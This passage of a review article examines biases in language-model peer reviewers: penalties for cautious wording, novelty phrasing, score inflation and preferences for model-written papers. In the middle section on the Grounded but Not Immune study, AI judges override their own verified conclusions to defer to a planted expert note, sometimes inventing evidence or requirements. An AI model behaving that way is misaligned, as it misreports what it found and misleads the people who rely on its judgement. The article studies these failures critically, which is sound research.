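Everything so far assumes that the rewriters did not change the science. Li and colleagues automatically checked structural elements of each document, such as citations, labels, links, image files, mathematical environments, code and the bibliography. If a rewrite altered these, the rewriter had to repair it or Li and colleagues discarded it. The checks did not test whether sentences about the results kept their meaning. For that, Li and colleagues relied on instructing the rewriter to preserve the reported values, comparisons and findings, while allowing it to revise captions, tables and the interpretation of results.

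This leaves room for changes that a careful reviewer should notice. Suppose a paper's original abstract reports that its method beats its rivals on three of five datasets. A muted version could drop that sentence and leave the numbers in a table. The paper would still contain every finding but make a weaker case for itself, so a reviewer who scored it lower wouldn't simply be reacting to tone. Opus 4.8's larger gaps are ambiguous for the same reason. It may have been better at changing the rhetoric or strayed further from the content.

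The effect of evidence framing could partly reflect a preference for positive results. Machine-learning papers usually propose a method and report that it beats others, so stressing the comparisons makes a positive result more visible. A reviewer that cared only about outcomes would also score that version higher if it had overlooked the result in the muted one. Papers with null results would help to separate this preference from a liking for emphasis. Stressing the comparisons in such a paper should lower the score if the reviewer dislikes null results, and raise it if the reviewer likes emphasis.

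*Style over Substance?* made a narrower change and checked it more extensively. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. The researchers then compared each version with the original using AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. The confident versions averaged 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. When the researchers removed hedges (such as "may" and "suggests") and boosters (such as "clearly" and "demonstrates") before comparing, the cautious average rose to 0.935 and the confident average stayed at 0.965. More than half of the difference therefore came from the words the experiment was meant to change. The rest may reflect changes in meaning.

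It is hard to change how certain a scientific claim sounds without changing the claim itself. The paper's examples, which are rewrites of its own text, show how the claim can change. The original describes a framework that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The cautious version has "while seeking to preserve" instead, which leaves open whether the framework succeeds. Elsewhere, the original requires that a rewrite preserve the content, and the confident version states as fact that it does. A reviewer who read these sentences literally would have a reason to trust the confident paper more.

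### Caution costs more than confidence gains

*Style over Substance?* gave both versions of each paper to six model reviewers, and all six favoured the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%, with ties for the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference, scoring it higher for 36% and lower for 27%. Its scores also varied most when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so chance decided many of its comparisons.

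The effect on decisions depended partly on how lenient a reviewer was. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, while the reverse was true for 2.8%. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL also clearly preferred confident wording, but their average scores were about 7 and 8, so the wording almost never changed whether a paper was accepted.

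Comparisons with the papers' original wording suggest that these models mostly penalise caution rather than reward confidence. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reworded the key claims of 100 ICLR 2025 papers in cautious, neutral and bold styles, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 review every version. The next table compares their results with those of the other two experiments, as average changes from the original paper on scales of about ten points.

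| Experiment | Cautious wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (novelty stance, five reviewers) | −0.35 | +0.19 |
| *Style over Substance?* (six reviewers) | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues (two reviewers) | −0.39 | −0.17 |

Cautious wording lowered scores in all three experiments, but confident wording raised them in only one. In *Style over Substance?*, all six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions higher than the originals, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower. The other two reviewers showed no significant difference.

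One reason for this asymmetry is that the originals were already confident, so the rewriter had few hedges to remove but could add many. The originals contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. The comparison with the originals is also flawed because the rewriter was instructed to delete references to appendices, which could make both rewritten versions look less complete. This doesn't affect the comparison between the confident and cautious versions.

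Wang and colleagues describe their bold versions as scoring nearly the same as the originals, but scores fell by a small, statistically significant 0.10 points for Gemini 2.5 and 0.24 for GPT-5.1. Cautious wording lowered Gemini 2.5's scores much more, by 0.52 points, while it lowered GPT-5.1's by 0.26, about the same as bold wording did. Neutral wording did not significantly change either model's scores. A reviewer who wanted claims to match the evidence would mark down overstatement and understatement alike, much as GPT-5.1 did, whereas Gemini 2.5 seems mainly to penalize caution.

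*Style over Substance?* also tried to isolate the words responsible. A program inserted hedges into the confident versions, raising their number from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words, and all three reviewers tested gave significantly lower scores. Removing the added boosters made a significant difference only to Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that hedges are the main cause, but scores also fell for all three reviewers when the program inserted boosters into the cautious versions. The program used word lists and simple rules, and either kind of insertion could produce an awkward phrase such as "may clearly suggest". Some of the drop in scores after adding hedges could therefore be due to clumsy sentences.

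On individual criteria, all six reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three gave them higher marks for clarity. The same study compared versions written in the style of native and non-native English speakers. Four of the six reviewers gave the native-style versions higher marks for clarity, while the other criteria and the overall rating hardly changed. So these models can limit the effect of a style difference to the clarity score, but they scored cautious wording as if it were a sign of weaker science.

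That comparison also complicates the idea that models simply copy human referees. *Style over Substance?* cites an experiment in which Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. The models showed almost no preference for native-sounding English in their overall ratings. None of the three experiments showed its rewrites to human referees, so it is unknown whether they would penalise the cautious versions as the models did.

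### A stricter prompt

An obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer to ignore style. Li and colleagues tried this with a strict prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the model not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and the ranking of papers stayed broadly the same (the rank correlation between the two prompts was 0.86).

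The strict prompt didn't make the reviewers less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues conclude that it changed the reviewers' severity without consistently strengthening or weakening the effects of rewriting. They cite the average effect of a rewrite, which was 0.003 points under the standard prompt and 0.020 under the strict one. But this average combines amplified and muted versions, whose effects largely cancel out, so it would be close to zero even for a very sensitive reviewer.

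The gaps between amplified and muted versions are more informative. The gap for evidence framing grew from 0.46 points under the standard prompt to 0.72 under the strict one. The gap for novelty stance grew from 0.47 to 0.61, while the gap for scope barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.43. The change in the evidence-framing gap varied by model. On GPT-5.5's rewrites, Qwen 3.5 Flash's gap shrank slightly, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 0.30 to 1.11.

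Gemini's high scores under the standard prompt may explain its jump. It gave the original papers an average of 7.7, and most scored 8 or more, close enough to the top of the scale to hide a preference. The strict prompt lowered its average to 6.5.

Prompts can make reviewers more sensitive to style. *Style over Substance?* told reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and presentation. Sonnet 4.6, which had shown no preference between native-style and non-native-style English, then scored the native-style version higher for 44% of papers and lower for 10%. Shortening the ordinary review instructions, however, left its strong preference for confident wording intact. When Li and colleagues told reviewers to disregard framing, it still influenced them. One possible reason is that a model that treats cautious wording as evidence of weak science doesn't classify its reaction as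 a response to presentation.

### Novelty claims in published abstracts

All these experiments used papers from one machine-learning conference. Evidence from other fields is weaker because it is observational. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) used 99,245 journal articles that universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's national research assessment. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of the 282 three-word phrases that Kousha and Thelwall had compiled as signals of a novelty claim, such as "the first attempt" and "study provides new".

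Three ChatGPT models rated each article from one to four stars using only its title and abstract. Abstracts with a novelty phrase scored higher on average in all four of the REF's broad subject groups. The difference ranged from 0.080 stars in health and life sciences to 0.106 in the social sciences.

The difference is in the same direction as Li and colleagues' result for novelty stance, but an obvious alternative explanation is that researchers who claim to have done something new often have. Kousha and Thelwall found a larger difference for originality than for significance or rigour in 30 of 34 subject areas. We would expect this whether the phrases influenced the models or the articles were more original.

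Expert scores for each article could have helped to decide between these explanations, but the REF deleted them. Kousha and Thelwall instead used the average score of each department's submitted articles. Articles with novelty phrases tended to rank higher by ChatGPT's scores than by these averages. Since every article from a department is assigned the same average, ChatGPT may simply have given higher scores to the department's more original work. Kousha and Thelwall rightly say that their findings don't establish that the phrases caused the higher scores.

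### Why honest null results are exposed

A reviewer that penalizes cautious wording can put null results at a disadvantage even if the outcome itself doesn't affect its judgment. An honest abstract for version B of the reading trial might report no clear evidence of a benefit and add that a modest one remains possible. A flat statement that tutoring doesn't work would sound more confident but go beyond the data. Version A has less of this problem, because readers generally accept "tutoring improved reading" as a summary of a significant result.

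Claims of novelty may create a similar disadvantage. A team that repeats an earlier study and finds no effect can't honestly call its work the first of its kind, although it can still claim to have learned something new.

The size of the disadvantage depends on how much more cautious null papers are. As a rough model, the gap between a positive and a null version of a study is

gap = δ + γh,

where δ is the reviewer's preference for the positive outcome, h is the number of extra hedges per 1,000 words in the null version, and γ is the number of points the reviewer takes off for each of them. *Style over Substance?* allows a crude estimate of γ. Its cautious versions had 12.8 more hedges per 1,000 words than its confident ones, and they scored 0.14 points lower with GPT-5.5, 0.41 lower with Sonnet 4.6 and 0.78 lower with GLM 4.7, an openly available Chinese model. If null papers had five extra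 hedges per 1,000 words, and each hedge cost the same, they would lose about 0.05, 0.16 and 0.30 points respectively with δ equal to zero. Five is only an illustration, and the estimate attributes the whole gap to hedges although the versions also differed in other ways.

Anyone trying to correct the reviewer needs to know whether version B loses 0.3 points for its result or for its wording. If δ is zero, a cautious positive paper loses as much as an equally cautious null paper, and a confidently worded null paper loses nothing. Authors could then recover the points by stating firmly what their data rule out, but firmer wording would not remove a penalty for the null result itself.

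Authors know their studies' weaknesses best, so heavy hedging may be a sign that they have doubts. A reviewer who has seen only the abstract could reasonably prefer the confident version for that reason. A reviewer with the full paper can check whether the evidence supports the claims, and should prefer cautious wording where the evidence is thin. *Style over Substance?* offers a partial test, since rejected papers presumably have thin evidence more often than accepted ones. The models favoured the confident versions of rejected papers about as often as those of accepted ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only one whose preference was not significant for rejected papers. Papers are rejected for many reasons besides weak evidence, so this doesn't prove that the models ignore weak evidence, but it gives no sign that they prefer cautious wording when the evidence is thin.

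Researchers could extend these experiments by grouping the papers by their main result and comparing the effect of cautious wording in each group. The existing samples are probably too small. If one in 20 of the 504 papers reported a null result, there would be about 25 such papers. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across papers, 25 papers are enough to reliably detect an average effect of about 0.45 points, but not 0.2 points. Researchers would need to seek out papers with null results or write their own.

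## Tests of agreement with beliefs, prompts and hypotheses

Swapping a study's result or rewording its claims changes the paper, but a preference for belief-confirming results also depends on what the reviewer, the prompter or the authors believed before anyone saw the data. An experiment can detect this preference only by measuring or controlling that belief.

### What the model already believes

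For the model's own beliefs, the experiment would have two steps. Experimenters first ask the model how likely it is that, say, weekly tutoring improves reading, without showing it any study. They then run an outcome-swap test on the same question. Let p_i be the probability the model gives to the effect in study *i*, and let d_i be how much higher it scores the positive version than the null one. The experimenters then fit

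d_i = α + β(p_i − 0.5) + ε_i,

where ε_i is the variation that the belief doesn't explain.

α is the gap for a hypothesis that the model gives a 50% chance of being true, so it measures positive-result preference, while β measures confirmation preference. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, a model would favour the positive version by 0.7 points if it gave tutoring a 90% chance of working, and would score the two versions equally if it gave tutoring a 20% chance. Such an experiment needs many studies. With 126, and assuming standard deviations of 0.8 points for the gaps and 0.25 for the model's probabilities, experimenters could reliably detect a β of about 0.8 but not a much smaller one.

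Some preference for belief-confirming results may be reasonable. Giving both versions the same soundness score assumes that the reviewer can see everything relevant about the method. Suppose that one trial in five has a hidden flaw that makes a significant result and a null result equally likely, and that sound trials have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A reviewer who is 90% sure that tutoring works should then put the chance of a hidden flaw at 31% after a null result and 15% after a significant one. This difference justifies checking the null version more closely, but it doesn't justify reporting flaws that aren't there.

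When scoring contribution, the same reviewer should tend to favour the null version because it is more surprising. A positive β for contribution would therefore be stronger evidence of bias than a positive β for soundness.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment with scientific findings. Igoe and colleagues did something like the first half when they asked models how probable biological hypotheses were, but they didn't ask for review scores. In Chopra and colleagues' experiment on humans, economists penalised null results more when experts had predicted a large effect. That corresponds to a positive β, with the experts' forecast in place of the reader's own belief.

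The subjects that models favour provide less direct evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two openly available models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. He looked for words more common in the higher-scoring half than in the lower-scoring half. When GPT-OSS-120B scored titles and abstracts, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher half and 3.2% of the lower half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%, respectively. Research on genes and cells also scored well, and research on patients and students scored poorly.

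Thelwall says it is unclear whether these differences reflect bias or the quality of the articles. Human assessors in the UK's REF 2021 also tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research. His comparison of the two models is more informative. Gemma 3 gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did, and they can't both be right about its quality, so at least one must be biased. But favoring a topic such as virology is different from favoring results that confirm a belief, since a reviewer can like a subject without having a view about what a given study should find.

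### What the prompter says

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how much telling a model what to think affects its judgement when it can check the facts itself. Their models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as reorganising files, fixing software and migrating databases. Each judge received a full record of what the agent had done and could investigate the outcome by, for example, running code, querying the database or searching the web. Automatic checks determined the correct answer.

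The experiment covered five datasets and four judges. Each judge assessed every item three times without a hint, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then repeated the three assessments with a note in the prompt that contradicted this verdict. The note claimed that an expert in the field had already reviewed the work and confidently determined that it met all the requirements, or that it did not meet some of them. The table pools the five datasets, and the percentages in its third column are calculated from the reported counts.

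| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned by the note | Accuracy when a note always contradicted the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 75.1% |

Overall, the note overturned about a quarter of the correct verdicts. The average across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, which gives small datasets equal weight, was 31%. A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, overturned 11% by the same average.

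Some verdicts would have changed on a second assessment anyway, and Brown and colleagues don't report how many. The reversal rate for the weak note is a rough upper limit, since it includes these chance reversals. Subtracting that entire rate from the rate for the confident note still leaves 20 percentage points.

In one database task, the agent had to add 200 customer records. When the judge was given no expert's note, it confirmed that all 200 were there and answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.99. When it was given a note that an expert had found the work unsuccessful, it again confirmed the 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then deferred to the expert and answered "no" with a confidence of 0.70.

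Deferring to an expert can be rational here, because the judges were wrong about a quarter of the time and could not have known that the notes were unreliable. But the database example is hard to defend this way. If we take the confidences at face value, the odds of success fell from 99 to 1 to about 0.43 to 1, a factor of 231. That shift would be justified only if an expert who caught every failure also wrongly failed at most one in 231 successful runs.

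This kind of reversal was common. Three people independently classified 97 cases in which a note had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. By majority vote, they found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it in 73% of cases, investigated less thoroughly than before in 18%, and invented evidence or a requirement in 9%.

The two Claude models were also more likely to defer to the note when they investigated for longer. Difficult cases probably take longer and are easier to get wrong, so this doesn't show that investigating made the models more deferential.

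In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a failed piece of work contained, and its answers depended heavily on the wording of an accompanying note. When the note stated that the work contained all the listed errors, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 65% of those it hadn't marked without the note. It accepted 22% when the note said that an expert had flagged the errors and asked it to verify this. Notes attributed to an expert had about twice the effect of notes attributed to another language model.

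On four of the five datasets, notes saying the work had failed also overturned more correct verdicts than notes saying it had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs, many of which came with passing tests. If the pattern holds for papers, an editor's passing remark that a submission looks weak would hurt its chances more than a friendly remark would help them.

Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to any earlier verdict. The share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. They wrote the line knowing what the notes would look like, so it might work less well against other kinds of hint.

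Judging completed tasks differs from reviewing papers because whether 200 records are in a database has a definite answer, while the significance of a paper doesn't. A reviewer could therefore adopt the prompter's opinion without contradicting anything it had checked, which may make deference easier and also harder to notice. The notes also gave an opinion of the work, as in "an expert found this trial weak", rather than a belief about its subject, as in "I doubt that tutoring helps". Only a prompt of the second kind would reveal a preference for results that agree with the prompter.

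General research on how models handle conflicting claims is even less closely related to reviewing. Brown and colleagues cite one study in which a model's stored beliefs overrode documents it had retrieved, and another in which a user's assertion overrode what the model knew. Neither effect shows how a model would score a sound trial with an unwelcome result. Thelwall cites a more relevant study, in which he and his colleagues found that non-neutrally worded prompts could bias a model's scores towards a research paradigm.

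### Reviews written to order

The largest experiment on the prompter's stance, in *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025), used real papers but gave much blunter instructions. It used ChatPDF, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models, to review submissions to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. It collected 81,850 reviews, using a neutral, a positive and a negative prompt for each paper.

Ratings followed the prompts almost perfectly. Under the positive prompt, nearly every paper received an 8 or 9 out of 10, and two received a 7. Under the negative prompt, every rating was 5 or lower, and most were 4. The neutral prompt produced ratings of 6 or higher for nearly all papers, which reflects general leniency.

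Demetrio and colleagues describe the three prompts as identical except for the word "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", but the prompts printed in their appendix also specify different ratings. The positive one tells the model to make sure that the review supports a positive recommendation and that the rating is not below 6. The negative one asks for a review that supports a negative recommendation and a rating no higher than 5. The split between the two sets of ratings therefore shows that the model followed explicit instructions rather than responding strongly to a small hint.

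This is still a problem for conferences, because a dishonest referee can get a plausible review to support any decision. But it is not evidence that language-model reviewers prefer belief-confirming results, since the prompts stated no belief about the subject and the papers' results didn't vary.

A better test would vary both the operator's expectation and the trial's result. In one prompt, the operator mentions expecting tutoring to help, and in another, expecting it to make no difference. Neither prompt asks for a favourable or unfavourable review. The model reviews both versions of the trial with each prompt, in separate sessions. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

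| | Prompter expects an effect | Prompter expects no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Null result | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The positive version scores 0.8 points higher on average, which is the positive-result preference. The confirmation preference is the average of the two cells in which the result matches the prompter's expectation (5.8) minus the average of the other two (5.4). The model therefore scores results 0.4 points higher on average when they agree with the prompter.

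Researchers could test the effect of agreement with the authors' hypothesis in the same way, by changing the prediction in the paper's introduction and keeping the prompt the same. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Demetrio and colleagues varied the paper's prediction.

### Papers that models write

Even when nobody states a belief, a model may favour papers that resemble what it would have written itself. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *LLM-REVal* by simulating a conference in which language models both wrote and reviewed papers.

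One study took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and gave each paper's keywords to a research agent. The agent searched the literature, proposed an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper in the conference's format. To keep the simulation affordable, it reported results it had predicted instead of running the experiments.

Every paper then went through a simulated review in which the model DeepSeek-R1 played all the roles. Three reviewers scored the paper, simulated authors replied, the reviewers scored it again, and an area chair (the person who oversees a paper's reviews) added a final score. Papers with an average of at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

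Model-written papers received an average score of 6.21 and human papers 5.94. The acceptance rates were much further apart, at 78% and 49%, because many papers scored close to the acceptance threshold. When Li, Gu and colleagues compared pairs of papers with the same keywords, the model-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also gave model-written papers higher average scores on the three topics they reviewed.

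The research agent then revised the rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to five rounds. After the first round, model-written papers had gained 0.30 points and human papers 0.36. Every model-written paper had passed after the second round, but 5% of the human papers still hadn't passed after the fifth.

Some of these gains are probably regression to the mean. Three other models, which had played no part in selecting the papers, scored the same model-written originals and first revisions. They scored the revisions 0.10, 0.19 and 0.00 points higher than the originals, compared with 0.30 for DeepSeek-R1.

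People didn't share the model's preference. Li, Gu and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead and asked 13 computer scientists, three of them co-authors of the study, which paper was better. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written each paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%.

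This is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages correspond to 17 and 10 of 30 judgments, and people choosing at random would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The model's scores are also most likely to be wrong where the leads are largest, so typical pairs might show less disagreement. The judges saw human papers without their figures and appendices, which could have made those papers look worse. The check doesn't support the idea that the model-written papers were better or establish that they were worse.

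Style may explain much of the difference in scores between human and model-written papers. Li, Gu and colleagues had a language model polish 40% of the text of human papers, with instructions to change the phrasing but preserve the content. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain nearly as large as the original gap.

The agent's invented results could also explain why the human papers scored lower. An agent that predicts the outcome of its own experiment will presumably often predict that its idea works. Its papers would then report positive results, confirm their own hypotheses and match what a similar model would predict. Ideas fail more often in real experiments. The lower scores could therefore reflect a preference for any of these three features, which a good experiment would separate. A simple check would be to have the agent write up each study twice, once with a success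 and once with a failure.

### Papers with critical findings

Li, Gu and colleagues also conclude that model reviewers are biased against critical statements. They noticed that low-scoring human-written papers often dealt with bias, risk, adversarial attacks or limitations. To test the pattern, they counted words from a list of negative terms in each abstract. Human-written papers with more of these words had lower scores, while the reverse was true of model-written papers.

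The word list is a poor measure of criticism because it includes "gap", "challenging", "sparsity" and "sensitivity", which are all common words in machine learning. An abstract that describes a method for closing the performance gap on a challenging task contains two of these words even though it reports a success.

Thelwall's data show how misleading word counts can be. The word "significant" appeared in 26.1% of the abstracts in GPT-OSS-120B's lower-scoring half and 19.3% of those in its higher-scoring half. This is probably because the clinical and survey studies that the model scored poorly mention significance tests more often than laboratory studies do, and because some of the abstracts report "no significant difference". The gap is therefore weak evidence that the model dislikes significant results.

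The opposite trend in model-written papers shows that neither the words nor the topics lower scores by themselves. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to tone, because the model-written abstracts stayed upbeat however many negative words they contained. That is plausible, given how reviewers respond to cautious wording, but they also report that negative words were positively correlated with sentiment polarity in the human-written papers. Taken literally, this means human-written abstracts with more negative words were more upbeat, which would contradict their explanation.

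A paper's score may depend more on its kind of contribution than on its tone. Papers about risk and fairness often evaluate existing systems rather than propose new ones. Li, Gu and colleagues print the simulated reviews of one such paper, on the fairness of language models that make predictions from tables of data. Its average score was 5.14. All three reviewers called the topic important, but their complaints included limited novelty, shallow analysis and the lack of a new method for reducing bias. The stated reasons may not have determined the scores, but they are ordinary objections that a human reviewer might also raise.

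Human reviewers at ICLR weren't enthusiastic about the persistently rejected papers either. They gave them about 5 out of 10 on average, though one was accepted. DeepSeek-R1 gave the original versions 5.49. The models may still have ranked these papers lower than human reviewers did, but it is hard to call this severe undervaluation.

An outcome-swap test could settle the matter. Reviewers would score one of two versions of an audit that checks whether a hiring model gives women's applications lower scores than equally good ones from men. One version would find a significant disparity, and the other would rule out all but a very small one. The first result is both positive and critical, so a preference for positive results would raise the audit's score, while a dislike of criticism would lower it. These effects could cancel out, so researchers would also need to compare the audits with studies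 like the reading trial, in which a positive result criticises nobody. If positive results raised scores by 0.5 points in those studies but only 0.1 in the audits, the 0.4-point difference would be an estimate of the penalty for criticism.

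## Comparisons of model scores with human scores

Researchers have seldom varied a paper's result, but they have often had models score papers that human referees had already reviewed. ICLR and some other conferences publish their reviews, which makes the comparison cheap. It measures score inflation, the average gap over *n* papers,

G = (1/n) Σ (a_i − h_i),

where a_i is the model's score for paper *i* and h_i is the average of its human scores.

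### The gap depends on the model and the prompt

Changing the prompt can remove most of the gap between model and human scores. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model, score 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024 under ten prompts. When the prompt contained only the paper and the review form, the model's ratings averaged 1.46 points above the human ones on a ten-point scale. Adding the conference's guidelines for referees barely changed the gap. Adding guidance on selectivity, with an instruction to choose the lower rating when undecided, cut it to 0.20 points.

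The model's ranking of the papers hardly improved. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.38 with the plainest prompt and 0.39 with the selective one. Another prompt supplied past score patterns and told the model to lower its preliminary rating, usually by about a point. This cut the gap between the average model and human ratings to 0.05, but the correlation fell to 0.32. Matching the human average is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because an operator can achieve it by telling the model to lower its ratings.

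Models from different companies also differ when given the same instructions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 and accepted 100 as posters and 100 as talks ("orals"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
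|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini rated rejected papers, posters and orals significantly higher than humans did. GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't differ significantly from humans on rejected papers or posters, but they rated orals lower. Human referees gave orals and posters significantly different scores, but none of the models did.

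The models probably had an advantage in telling accepted papers from rejected ones. According to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the public PDF of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, while the public PDF of a rejected paper is the version the referees read. The accepted papers may therefore already include fixes for problems the referees raised.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, avoided this problem by collecting 50 ICLR 2026 submissions before revised versions appeared. Human referees gave these papers an average of 4.3. GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and two openly available models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, each gave them 7.9.

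In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of models, testing 12 on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Most of the models scored papers higher than humans did. Four had especially large gaps, including Llama-3.3-70B, whose scores ranged from 1.50 points above human scores at ICLR 2023 to 2.43 above at NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 scored papers 0.45 points below humans at ICLR 2023 and 0.54 below at ICLR 2025.

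GPT-5.4 may have scored papers lower than humans did partly because of which papers were chosen. Li, Xiong and colleagues balanced their ICLR 2025 sample across rejections, posters, spotlights and orals, so about three-quarters of its papers had been accepted. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison, the same model was harsher than humans only on orals. Its average score could be close to the human average on an ordinary pool of submissions, where most papers are rejected.

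*Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, by Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, found that humans generally gave higher scores than language models. The study used 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, half of them accepted. At ICLR, humans averaged 5.70, GPT-4o mini 5.53, Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.50 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 4.38. At NeurIPS, the two Gemini models averaged about half a point below humans, while GPT-4o mini averaged 0.08 points above them.

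The prompt is a likely reason for this result. Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to act as rigorous reviewers, to match the conference's acceptance rate and to directly reject unsound, badly presented or unoriginal papers. Qin and colleagues changed one model's average score by more than a point with similar guidance, so this result doesn't conflict with the others. But it does show that not all model reviewers are lenient.

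### A shift upwards and a narrowing of the scale

An average doesn't show how the scores are spread. A *shift* adds the same amount to every score, while a *narrowing* pulls the scores closer together. The table shows how each change would affect five papers with human scores from 3 to 7, at an imaginary conference that accepts papers scoring 6 or more.

| Paper | Human score | Shifted up by 2 | Narrowed | Shifted and narrowed |
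|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Number accepted | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The shift doesn't change the ranking, but it doubles the number of papers that pass. The conference could undo that increase by raising the threshold to 8.

Narrowing is harder to undo. It preserves the order in the table only because the scores are exact. If the form allows only whole numbers, all five papers in the last column get a 7. If it allows decimals but each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, C will score higher than D about 39% of the time when each paper gets a single review. With the original one-point gap, this would happen 8% of the time.

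In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) found that a model's ratings were higher than human ratings and less spread out. They chose 232 ICLR 2025 submissions to cover the whole range of human ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini rate each from its title and abstract. The model's ratings averaged 2.13 points above the human ones, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8. Because 87 papers tied for the highest score, the ratings could not be used to select a top 20.

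Models also bunch their ratings when they judge ideas instead of papers. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. The 6,749 participants returned 25,139 sets of ratings for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Three models that rated the hypotheses on the same nine-point scale mostly used its upper middle. Encouraging them to give extreme ratings increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. The hypotheses came without results, so these ratings can't show whether models prefer positive results.

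Several studies report that models overrate weak papers most. In Qin and colleagues' data, four models' ratings exceeded human ratings by 2.40 to 3.22 points for the papers that humans rated lowest, and by 1.19 to 1.73 points for papers in the middle. Model scores that fall in a narrow range around a high value would produce this pattern, but regression to the mean in the human ratings would also contribute to it.

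Huang and Zhou estimate that the average human rating at ICLR 2025 has a reliability of 0.663, so about a third of the variation between papers comes from disagreement among referees. If the average paper scores 5, a paper with a human average of 3 has an expected merit of 5 − 0.663 × 2, or about 3.7. A perfectly accurate reviewer would therefore appear to overrate it by about 0.7 points.

Chance alone does not explain the whole pattern. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* compared clear rejections (average human score 3.4) with clear acceptances (average 6.8). Given the reliability above, a perfect judge's average scores for the two groups would differ by about 2.3 points. The two models it tested gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 in every group when they read only the text.

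Comparing standard deviations can exaggerate how much narrower the spread of model scores is than that of human scores. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, the standard deviation was 1.9 for human scores and 1.0 for GPT-5's. But the human figure appears to describe individual referees' scores, which vary partly because referees disagree about the same paper. Fichtl and colleagues' figures for accepted and rejected papers imply that the papers' average human scores varied by only about 1.25 points. At NeurIPS, the scores from Bonifazi and colleagues' two Gemini models varied slightly more than the average human scores.

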